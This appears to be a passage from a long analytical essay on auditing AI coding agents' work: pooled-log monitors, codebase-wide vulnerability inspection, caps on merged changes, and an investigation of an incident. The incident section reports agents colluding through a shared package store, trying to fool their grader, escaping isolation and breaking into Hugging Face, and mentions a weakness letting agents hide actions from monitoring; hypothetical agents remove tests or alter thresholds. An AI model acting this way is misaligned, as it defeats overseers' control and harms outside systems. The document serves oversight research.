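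The case is good evidence that an investigator who has a lead can learn more from related sessions by examining them together than separately. It is weaker evidence that a program could find such an operation from faint signals alone. The operation's peak rate of several requests a second was a strong signal, and some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic says it has since begun prototyping earlier detection and developing techniques for investigating large distributed operations. The company can see only what happens on its own models, so if a group did part of its work with another company's agents, neither company could pool all the logs.

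### When every event seems linked

Security researchers have been linking events across logs for years, often with a *provenance graph*, a map of the programs, files and network connections on a running computer, with a line wherever one may have affected another. Unlike the provenance records for agents' work, which cover finished artifacts, the graph covers individual operations on a machine. An investigator starts from a suspicious event and follows the lines back to its causes and forward to its effects.

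Logs seldom show which input led to which output. *HADES* (2024) explains that analysts cautiously treat each input to a long-running program as a cause of every later output. If a program reads one file and then writes another, 1,000 times over, the graph gets 500,500 links, even if each file written depended only on the one read just before it. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that some graphs have over a million links. It cites a survey in which technical managers said that, given their workload, a graph should have about 10 to 100. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), existing methods only lessen the problem, and recording events in finer detail would address its cause.

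Agent logs have an advantage here because an episode is a fairly short run with a clear start and end. This limits the number of links, much as HADES does by splitting activity at each login. Within an episode, however, everything the agent reads enters the same context and may affect everything it writes afterwards. Also, if every agent starts by reading the same standing instructions, a rule that links episodes through common files links all of them. An auditor would have to leave that file out of her search, although instructions planted there would reach more agents than instructions planted in any other file.

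Research on these graphs also gives reason for caution about complicated detectors. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several machine-learning systems under equal conditions on four public datasets. A detector that listed the program names and file paths from the training period and flagged anything new matched or beat them on key measures. A more elaborate model clearly outperformed the other learned systems on only one dataset, which had the most complete and varied descriptions of events. Pooled monitors for agents should also have to beat a list like that. In the sales-report example, checking against a list of the outside addresses that the company's jobs normally contact would have flagged change 47 without any statistics.

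Guerra and colleagues also found that several systems could raise an alarm about an attack without identifying enough of the programs involved for an investigator to reconstruct it. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if it triggers a single refusal, so their recall figures don't measure how much of the campaign an auditor could reconstruct afterwards.

### Reading other people's transcripts

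A company that pools logs across customers has to keep transcripts from people who have done nothing wrong and compare them with other customers' transcripts. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model reads excerpts from several accounts before it decides on one person's request, so a customer may get a refusal partly because of what other people typed. The excerpts can contain confidential code or, as in Khan and Kumar K S's data, what look like passwords. Nian, Cao and colleagues note in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) that exposing detailed traces of agents' work creates privacy risks and runs into compliance constraints.

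A company can reduce the risk by storing less. A cumulative-sum test needs only one number per account. Magnet needs only the row of yes-or-no answers, so the company could delete the text once the model has recorded them. But then nobody can check an alarm against what the person wrote. Even without the text, a record that a named customer has collected four of the five components of an attack is sensitive, and it may be wrong.

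Better grouping makes the privacy problem worse. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses to connect one attacker's accounts. A company that does this can also connect the accounts of customers who keep their work separate for legitimate reasons.

### A company's own agents

Most of these objections are weaker when a company pools only the logs of its own coding agents. The company already holds the transcripts, and it can inform the employees who assign the tasks about the monitoring. A false alarm takes some of an engineer's time rather than denying a customer an answer. Employment and data protection law may still restrict how the company uses the logs.

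Grouping episodes is also easier because the company issues the accounts, so nobody can spread a task over dozens of new ones. If the company keeps provenance records, it knows each episode's ticket, owner and repository and can group by these instead of by similar wording. Changes 12, 47 and 83 would then fall into one group because they concern the same reporting job, even if their text looks very different. The company can also plant harmless test cases in its own traffic to estimate the monitor's recall.

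Independence, on the other hand, is harder to get, because all the agents may share one model, one set of instructions and one codebase.

Pooled statistics also detect only departures from normal. If every copy of a model tends to read more customer data than its tasks need, that habit is part of the normal rate, and no running total will rise because of it. A company could instead use a reference rate measured on an earlier model. A test for change would then detect the difference when the company switched models, unless the earlier model had the same habit.

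## The case for inspecting the whole codebase at intervals

Provenance records, cumulative diffs and pooled logs all depend on something from the past: a signed statement, an accepted baseline or a stored transcript. Supporters of whole-codebase inspection prefer to start from the code that runs today, because that code determines, for example, whether customer records leave the company, no matter who wrote it or in how many steps. So every few months an inspector (a person, a program or both) examines all of the code as if for the first time.

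The inspector therefore needs no trusted baseline. Once an audit has accepted the reporting job's wider permission and its network call, later cumulative diffs omit them, but an inspector reading the whole service will still see both.

### When new code meets old

A change to code can make an old, harmless mistake dangerous. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. A commit from 2003 contained a harmless mistake, which became a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use, when somebody reorganized the code in 2010. A diff against a 2009 baseline would have shown the 2010 edits but not the 2003 lines they left unchanged. Reviewers missed the flaw for 16 years, and according to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

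Vulnerabilities often build up over several changes. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects. They started from the commit that fixed each one and used *git blame* to find the earlier commits that the repaired lines came from. On average, 4.71 commits had contributed to a vulnerability. More than one commit had contributed in 61 percent of cases, and the contributions were spread over about four years on average.

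These numbers are probably too high. When the researchers checked a sample of 376 links between a commit and a vulnerability, only 68 percent were correct. Also, when several commits contribute to a vulnerability, it doesn't always result from their combination, as the leak in the sales report did. The average number of contributing commits was highest for SQL injection, at 18.36, largely because developers repeated the same mistake in many places. A reviewer could have caught each instance without seeing the others.

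### How long faults survive

Reviewers of earlier changes have missed many faults that a later inspection could find. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 published vulnerabilities from 11 large open-source projects. The vulnerabilities stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was about three years. The average was 758 days in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and 2,602 days in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For most of the vulnerabilities, the researchers had to estimate when the fault was introduced from the age of the surrounding code. A single estimate can be years off, but the errors largely cancel out in the averages.

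The lifetimes fit an exponential curve well, except for the very oldest faults:

share fixed within *t* days = 1 − e^(−t/1501)

Statisticians call a curve of this shape *memoryless*. The chance that someone fixes a fault within the next year is about 22 percent, whether the fault is new or has already survived five years. Inspectors should therefore not skip a file just because it has been in use for a long time. The curve covers only faults that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many remain.

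Some evidence suggests that continued searching reduces the stock of vulnerabilities. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) found that both programs became less vulnerable over the years, although developers' newer code was not necessarily more secure than their older code. A company whose agents add code every day can't count on the same improvement.

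Historically, finding a fault took much longer than fixing it. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks and the time from disclosure to a released fix at 4.4 weeks, though its method probably overstates the first figure. Better tools don't always shorten the search. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software and watch for crashes, had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of the memory faults they are designed to catch.

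### How an inspection works

An inspection can begin with a program that maps the places where outside data enters the software, such as web forms and uploaded files. The map also lists what each component may read and which addresses it can contact. For the sales-report service, one line of the map would show that the reporting job can read full customer records and contact an outside company, which is enough to justify a question.

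*Static analysis*, which comes next, uses a program to examine the code without running it. The program can, for example, follow a customer's address from the database query to an outgoing message, or search for known dangerous patterns. Iannone and colleagues found that developers removed faults in the handling of outside input sooner than other kinds, and suggest that the many static analysis tools for this problem may be the reason.

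A language model then searches for faults that no fixed pattern describes. Carlini and colleagues put the project in an isolated environment without internet access and ask an agent to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and reports either a vulnerability or that it found nothing. To keep agents from finding the same fault, the team asks each one to focus on a different file. A model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting fault, and the agents start with the highest-rated files.

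Running the program also confirms the finding. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, makes false reports of memory faults very rare. The same team used an earlier model to find 112 such faults in Firefox and reported them to its makers, and all 112 were real. Once a fault is confirmed, another agent reads the report and filters out problems that are real but trivial.

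In the last step, *triage*, people check the reports, judge how serious each fault is and decide what to fix first. Experts reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of them and were within one level in 98 percent.

### Planted faults in 54 million lines

Unlike reports of faults found in real software, the results of the AI Cyber Challenge can show how many faults the inspector missed, because the organizers planted faults and knew how many there were. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran the competition for two years and announced the results of the final in August 2025. The seven finalists entered programs that searched real open-source projects written in C and Java. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, explains that teams scored points for finding a vulnerability, proving it existed and patching it, and that the rules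 prohibited human help. The programs ran by themselves for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities and wrote patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

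These totals combine the results of seven programs, so a company that ran only one would probably find less. The planted faults also had to be provable, which made them easier to detect than the leak in the sales report.

The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, of which only $82,000 went to the models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The total comes to less than $7 per thousand lines of code, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities, planted and real. DARPA's best-known figure, about $152, is the price of one scored success, such as a proof or a patch, and a single fault could lead to several. Because the total covers seven teams searching the same code, one team working alone might have found its share for less per vulnerability.

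Two of the top three teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that the third, Theori, relied mostly on language models, spent the least per vulnerability patched and found the largest number of real vulnerabilities in Java. After the final, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for using their programs on important real software. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in that software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

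### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the model. They chose projects that experts had already audited many times, because such code no longer has faults that are easy to find.

One was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs of the model cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one, a 27-year-old fault that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found this fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search. In FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found the 16-year-old fault along with several others. The team doesn't consider that fault critical, since it would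 be hard to exploit.

The researchers drew a practical lesson from a third case, a 17-year-old fault in the FreeBSD operating system. Human auditors with limited time skip files they assume someone has already checked. Agents are cheap enough to run that a company can have them read those files too.

The study also gives a reason to repeat an inspection of code that hasn't changed. The team tested its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Code that passed an inspection in February may fail one in April because a better model is inspecting it, and outsiders will be able to use that model too.

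Anthropic sells these models and chose which results to present. When it published them, maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found, so it withheld the details of the rest and outsiders couldn't check them. The researchers published hashes of some of the withheld reports so that readers can later confirm that they existed in April.

### The backlog after the search

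The same model family has since searched on a much larger scale. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a *ledger* of findings. The table shows results as of 2 November 2026, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

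| Findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| of which duplicates | 1,654 |
| of which withdrawn | 419 |
| of which not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which reported but not fixed | 4,866 |
| of which fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck, a security vendor, calls this a staggering failure. In the eight weeks before that date, Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates and only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it partly correct and partly based on a misreading.

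It is fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the 5,083 candidates that maintainers have received or fixed than with all 37,966. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so nobody knows yet how many of the 37,966 are real. The fixes are about 4 percent of the 5,083, and even that share may be too low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the ledger listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421. KIberblick adds that the companies in the project repair faults in their own products without announcing it. Still, no available count suggests that fixing has kept pace with finding.

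Human review is the bottleneck. By 8 October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of Anthropic's more than 29,000 candidates. The company then introduced a service that lets maintainers request a scan and triage the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

Unchecked reports can create a lot of work for maintainers. Of 34 that Anthropic sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. But according to Anthropic's ledger, 94.2 percent of the findings reviewed by outside firms are true positives. Curl may be unusual, and unchecked reports should do worse than checked ones. A security firm may also accept a fault as real even if the maintainer does not consider it a vulnerability. Anthropic warns that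 its true positives are only a proxy for impact and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure.

Valid reports can overwhelm maintainers too. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. The OpenSSL team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

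A company that inspects its own code is better placed than these volunteers because it can assign engineers to the repairs. But a Red Hat manager quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) estimates that the largest US companies take more than 40 days on average to patch even a critical vulnerability. Agents can write patches much faster, as they did in DARPA's competition, but each patch is another agent-written change that somebody has to review. If the engineers haven't worked through one inspection's findings before the next, they will have to separate the old faults from the new ones.

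### Faults that no crash reveals

Most of this evidence concerns faults that can be shown by running a program, usually because it crashes. A *logic fault* leaves the software running normally while it does something its designers meant to prevent. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic faults, including ways to log in without permission, but that they can't confirm these with the near-perfect reliability they have for memory faults.

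A login page has an obvious purpose, but it is less obvious whether a sales-report job may send customer details to an error tracker. An inspector can put an invented customer into a copy of the database and check whether the name appears in the outgoing messages. If it does, the data would leave the company, but she still needs to know whether the company allows this. The test that change 83 removed may have been the only code that expressed that rule. An inspector who looks only at the present version can't find the test, while an auditor with a cumulative diff sees it among the removed tests.

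Other changes are even harder to demonstrate. Suppose an agent changes the sales calculation so that it no longer subtracts refunds, or raises the threshold for requiring a second approval on a payment from $1,000 to $10,000. The code still runs without errors, and it passes the tests if the agent has updated them to match. An inspector who sees the $10,000 threshold has no reason to doubt it unless she knows that somebody once decided on $1,000.

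A company can reduce this problem by keeping a list of such decisions outside the code, where the agents can't edit it, and having the inspector compare the code with the list. A rule like "Payments above $1,000 need a second approval" is easy to turn into a test, but it is hard to test for a rule like "The sales figure should give a fair picture" or for one that nobody thought to write down.

### Reading in parts

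A large codebase doesn't fit into a model's context. If a model can read 50,000 lines at once and the company has two million, it has to read the code in at least 40 parts. If the reporting job's permission is in one part and its network call is in another, the inspection can miss the combination, just as the reviewers of single changes did. Reading every pair or triple of parts together would prevent some of these misses but require much more reading.

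Agents can do better than this suggests, because they don't have to read everything in order. Each of Carlini and colleagues' agents concentrated on one file but had the whole project available and could follow a call from one file into another. In the Linux kernel, the model also combined two, three and sometimes four separate weaknesses into a working attack, so a model can reason about faults in different places once it has found them. But each of those weaknesses was a fault in its own right and could be found on its own. In the sales report, the permission and the network call each look ordinary, so an agent reading one has no particular reason to look for the other.

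The order of reading can add to the problem. In the ranking from 1 to 5, a file that only defines constants gets a 1, because it can't contain the kind of fault the team was looking for. A list of permissions looks much like a file of constants, so it may also be ranked low. A company that worries about leaks would have to tell the model to rank permission files and tests near the top, and would then have less money for inspecting the files that process data from the internet.

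The map from the start of the inspection is the best remedy, because short descriptions of all the components may fit into one context when the code doesn't. The model can then compare all the components at once and go back to the code wherever two descriptions look worrying together. This depends on the descriptions including the relevant details. If an agent summarizes change 47 as "sends error reports to a tracking service", the summary is accurate, but it omits that the reports contain the job's whole output.

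## The case for limiting agent work to what can be audited

Provenance records, cumulative diffs and pooled logs all give an auditor more to read, and could leave a company with a backlog like Project Glasswing's. Supporters of a limit think a company should not let the work grow in the hope that auditing will catch up. They would have the sales-report team merge 40 changes a week instead of 100 until it has shown that it can examine more.

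Limiting the number of changes agents make does not find faults by itself. Agents making 40 changes a week could still produce the leak in the sales report, though it would take longer than at 100 a week. The team has to use the extra time to examine the changes as a group.

### A backlog that grows by 60 a week

Suppose an audit has just accepted a codebase built from 1,000 changes. Agents then merge *a* = 100 changes a week after ordinary review, and auditors can examine *c* = 40 a week to the full standard. With *N* = 1,000 changes at the start, the share of the codebase that nobody has audited after *t* weeks is

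U(t) = (a − c)·t / (N + a·t)

| Week | Changes merged since the start | Changes waiting for an audit | Unaudited share | Wait for a change merged now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% | 15 weeks |
| 26 | 2,600 | 1,560 | 43% | 39 weeks |
| 52 | 5,200 | 3,120 | 50% | 78 weeks |

After a year, half of the codebase is unaudited, and a fault merged that week will wait a year and a half for an auditor who takes the oldest changes first. The unaudited share eventually approaches (a − c)/a, where a is the number of changes merged each week and c is the number audited, or 60 percent. If the agents speed up to 400 changes a week and the auditors don't speed up, it approaches 90 percent. The calculation counts all changes as equal and assumes that auditing never gets slower, which is optimistic because auditors have to compare each change with an ever larger codebase.

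### Caps and stop rules

The simplest limit is a cap on merged changes per reviewer, say ten a week. People can get around it by making each change bigger, since a change of any size counts as one. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) describes a pull request of about 19,000 lines to Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser. A senior Node.js developer submitted it in January 2026 after heavy use of Claude Code. He said he had reviewed all of it himself, but the dispute that followed was partly about whether anyone can review a diff of that size.

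A stop rule lets agents merge freely until the audit backlog reaches a set size. The agents in the table would reach a limit of 200 changes in a little over three weeks. After that they could merge only 40 changes a week, the rate at which the auditors finish, so in the long run a stop rule allows no more output than a cap. But it can let agents merge more during a busy fortnight, and it guarantees that no change waits more than five weeks for an audit.

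### Leaving fewer combinations to check

A company can also reduce how much there is to audit. The leak required a job that could both read customer records and contact an outside address. If the platform that runs the jobs blocks any job from doing both, regardless of its code, change 12 still goes through, but change 47 fails the first time it runs, and the missing test no longer exposes customers' details this way. The auditor has to check the rule and its exceptions, which is far less work than checking a hundred changes for every way they might combine.

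Separating codebases can help in the same way, but only if it also separates the running software. Spreading the three changes over three repositories would make the leak harder to find. If instead one service held the customer records and passed only sales totals to the reporting job, agents could rewrite the job repeatedly without giving it access to customers' names. The auditor could then concentrate on the service and what it passes on.

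For some properties, a *machine-checked proof* can replace reading the code. Someone first writes a precise statement of the property, such as "no value from the customer table reaches a message to an outside address". A program called a proof checker then verifies a proof that the code has this property for every possible input, whereas a test tries only selected inputs. An agent can write the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent, because the checker rejects any invalid step. If a later change breaks the property, the proof fails and the merge system blocks the change.

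People still have to read the property and keep it where agents can't edit it, or an agent could weaken it as easily as change 83 removed the test. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Agents could now do much of that writing, but most business software has no specification to prove it against.

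### Maintainers who closed the door

Volunteers who run open-source projects have gone furthest in limiting what they accept. Godot Engine (2026), the project behind a free tool for making video games, said that AI had made pull requests easier to produce, while the work of reviewing them and the number of reviewers had stayed the same. It said it could no longer ignore its shortage of reviewers, as it had for years. It announced that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to submit a new feature or a major reorganization, and that it would ban substantial AI-written code from anyone. It already blocked autonomous agents.

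Other projects had similar reasons. Kyverno, which checks the settings of cloud software, wrote its AI policy after a maintainer reported 20 new pull requests in 15 minutes. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) attributes the policy to limited human attention, not hostility toward AI. Shigeoka lists several projects that changed who may submit code.

| Project | 2026 | Restriction |
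|---|---|---|
| tldraw, a drawing tool | January | A program closes outsiders' pull requests automatically |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | January | Maintainers close uninvited pull requests without review |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | February | Newcomers need an existing member to vouch for them |
| Jazzband, which maintained 84 Python projects | March | The group announced that it was shutting down |
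| Ladybird, a browser engine | June | Only maintainers may change the code |

Codex's inclusion is striking because OpenAI sells the kind of tool that caused the problem. A Codex maintainer called outside pull requests a "bottleneck rather than a force multiplier". However, the analyst firm RedMonk wrote after tldraw's decision that the vast majority of open-source projects were still undecided.

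The restrictions are good evidence that projects can run out of review capacity, but weaker evidence that limiting agent work solves the problem. They mostly limit who may submit code. Most of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day, and none of the projects in the table capped changes at the number its reviewers could properly examine. Some of the reading also moved to feature requests. After Codex stopped accepting outside code, outsiders sent requests with finished code attached on their own copies of the project. Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, ruled this out in advance. He also worried about people who patiently earn maintainers' trust in order to abuse it, but a maintainers-only rule would not have kept out the author of the xz backdoor, who had become a maintainer.

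Limits also turn away people a project would like to keep. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) warns that too much friction keeps out people and their ideas. Godot's maintainers share the concern because newcomers may later become reviewers. The developer Schmalbach prefers a cap on pull requests because it allows a beginner to work on one change but stops someone who submits many generated ones.

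### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The first pause, in August 2026, followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have critical cyberattack abilities. For two weeks, the latest models OpenAI planned to release did not undergo *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model practices tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks and that it had slowed down to meet them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the changes caused significant costs and delays to research.

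OpenAI paused a second time after a research model got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. It stopped that training run and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to do more *red-teaming* (deliberate attacks on its own system). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

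In the attacks, OpenAI's agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their restricted environments, reach the internet and communicate across boundaries meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed what they found and now trains these models without live internet access. The pause therefore exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have remained while training continued. The results also show that boundaries such as narrow permissions and separate systems can have faults, which is a risk for anyone who relies on them instead of audits.

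It is less clear whether the safeguards are now sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, conducted a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

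OpenAI's conditions for resuming concerned security and did not require it to clear any backlog of unaudited work. Its guidelines of 28 September come closer to a stop rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The company aspires to make these a full *safety case*, a complete, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, as in aviation. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team has to write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and each of the senior reviewers can veto the run.

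Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of it would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines also cover only RL training, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they don't limit how much code OpenAI's agents merge.

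OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. It acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Such a threshold would apply the same principle to a model's abilities instead of the number of changes it makes.

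### Building the monitoring instead

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, agree that no mature system exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity at which companies deploy them, but they want companies to build the means to do so. In their example, a bank uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and the data is spread over several companies that don't share it. When an automated monitor raises an alert, a person who knows the field still has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment.

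They recommend that companies start by matching monitoring to risk, with much more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarizes meetings. They also address the objection that companies should constrain agents instead. They agree that constraints matter, but argue that constraints depend on people predicting the failures, while monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument against relying on narrow permissions, since a rule against combining customer records with outside addresses helps only if somebody has thought of that combination. The argument is weaker against a cap on volume, because setting one doesn't require predicting what will go wrong.

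Srikumar and Nguyen also give a reason to keep the limit open to revision. Anthropic cut the extra computing for one of its safety monitors from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on the small share the light check flagged. A limit based on the older figure would soon have been far too strict. But the change only reduced computing. It doesn't give the people who judge the alerts any more time.

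### What a limit gives up

The main objection is that a cap would block useful work. The load per reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a cap at the old load would have blocked about half of the pull requests, even though reverts had not increased. Some of the blocked changes would have been security fixes. A company could exempt urgent fixes, but many teams would have called change 12 urgent because it fixed a broken report.

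A company that limits itself may also lose ground to others that don't. Altman and Brockman cite the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety gains from cutting data centers off from the internet would justify the burden for a company that did it alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). In this case OpenAI was not alone, since Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. But that is one example from a few tense months, and a company would be unwise to count on its competitors doing the same.

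Narrow permissions don't prevent drift within what they allow. The reporting job has to be able to calculate sales, so no access rule will stop an agent from changing the calculation until it no longer subtracts refunds. A proof has the same weakness. If the proved property covers only messages to outside addresses, the proof remains valid when the job starts writing customer records to a log file that an outside contractor can read.

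A company could lose less output by limiting only the riskiest changes, such as those that touch permissions, network destinations, outside packages or tests. Suppose 15 of the 100 changes each week are of this kind. The agents could merge the other 85 without waiting, and the auditors could examine all 15 and still have time for 25 of the 85. Changes 12, 47 and 83 would all be among the 15. The change that stops subtracting refunds would be among the 85, and if the auditors chose their 25 at random, they would have about a 29 percent chance of reading it.

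## Whether the records can be trusted

Even a team that merges only 40 changes a week can misjudge them if the transcripts are false. Provenance records and pooled logs are useful only if someone accurately recorded what the agents did. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of this, because outside investigators checked how complete and truthful the logs of more than a thousand agents were.

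The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. Together they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They got onto the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

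### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

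The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation.

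OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the public version to quote thirty of them, so it paraphrases others. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text doesn't mention, and they state that it had not.

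### Checking one record against another

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

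For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it simply searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them, only the likely author of six, and nothing for the remaining one.

From this they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. The sample supports that estimate, because if the true share were 95 percent, a sample of 100 would have at most one miss only about 4 percent of the time. Their estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of these agents' activity on the board is less certain, since 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 86 to 97 percent.

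The missing activity had ordinary causes. Some transcripts ended while the agent was still posting. Others had gaps because the agent's *container*, the closed-off environment in which it runs commands, had been reset to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it did not remember sending.

Agents also exchanged files through outside services. The test would miss any agent that communicated only this way, because it would be missing from both the board and the transcripts. The investigators think such channels carried a small minority of the communication.

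Any company could run the same test on its own records by picking 100 merged commits at random and looking for the transcript behind each. If it can't find ten of the transcripts, a pooled monitor probably never checked about a tenth of the merged work.

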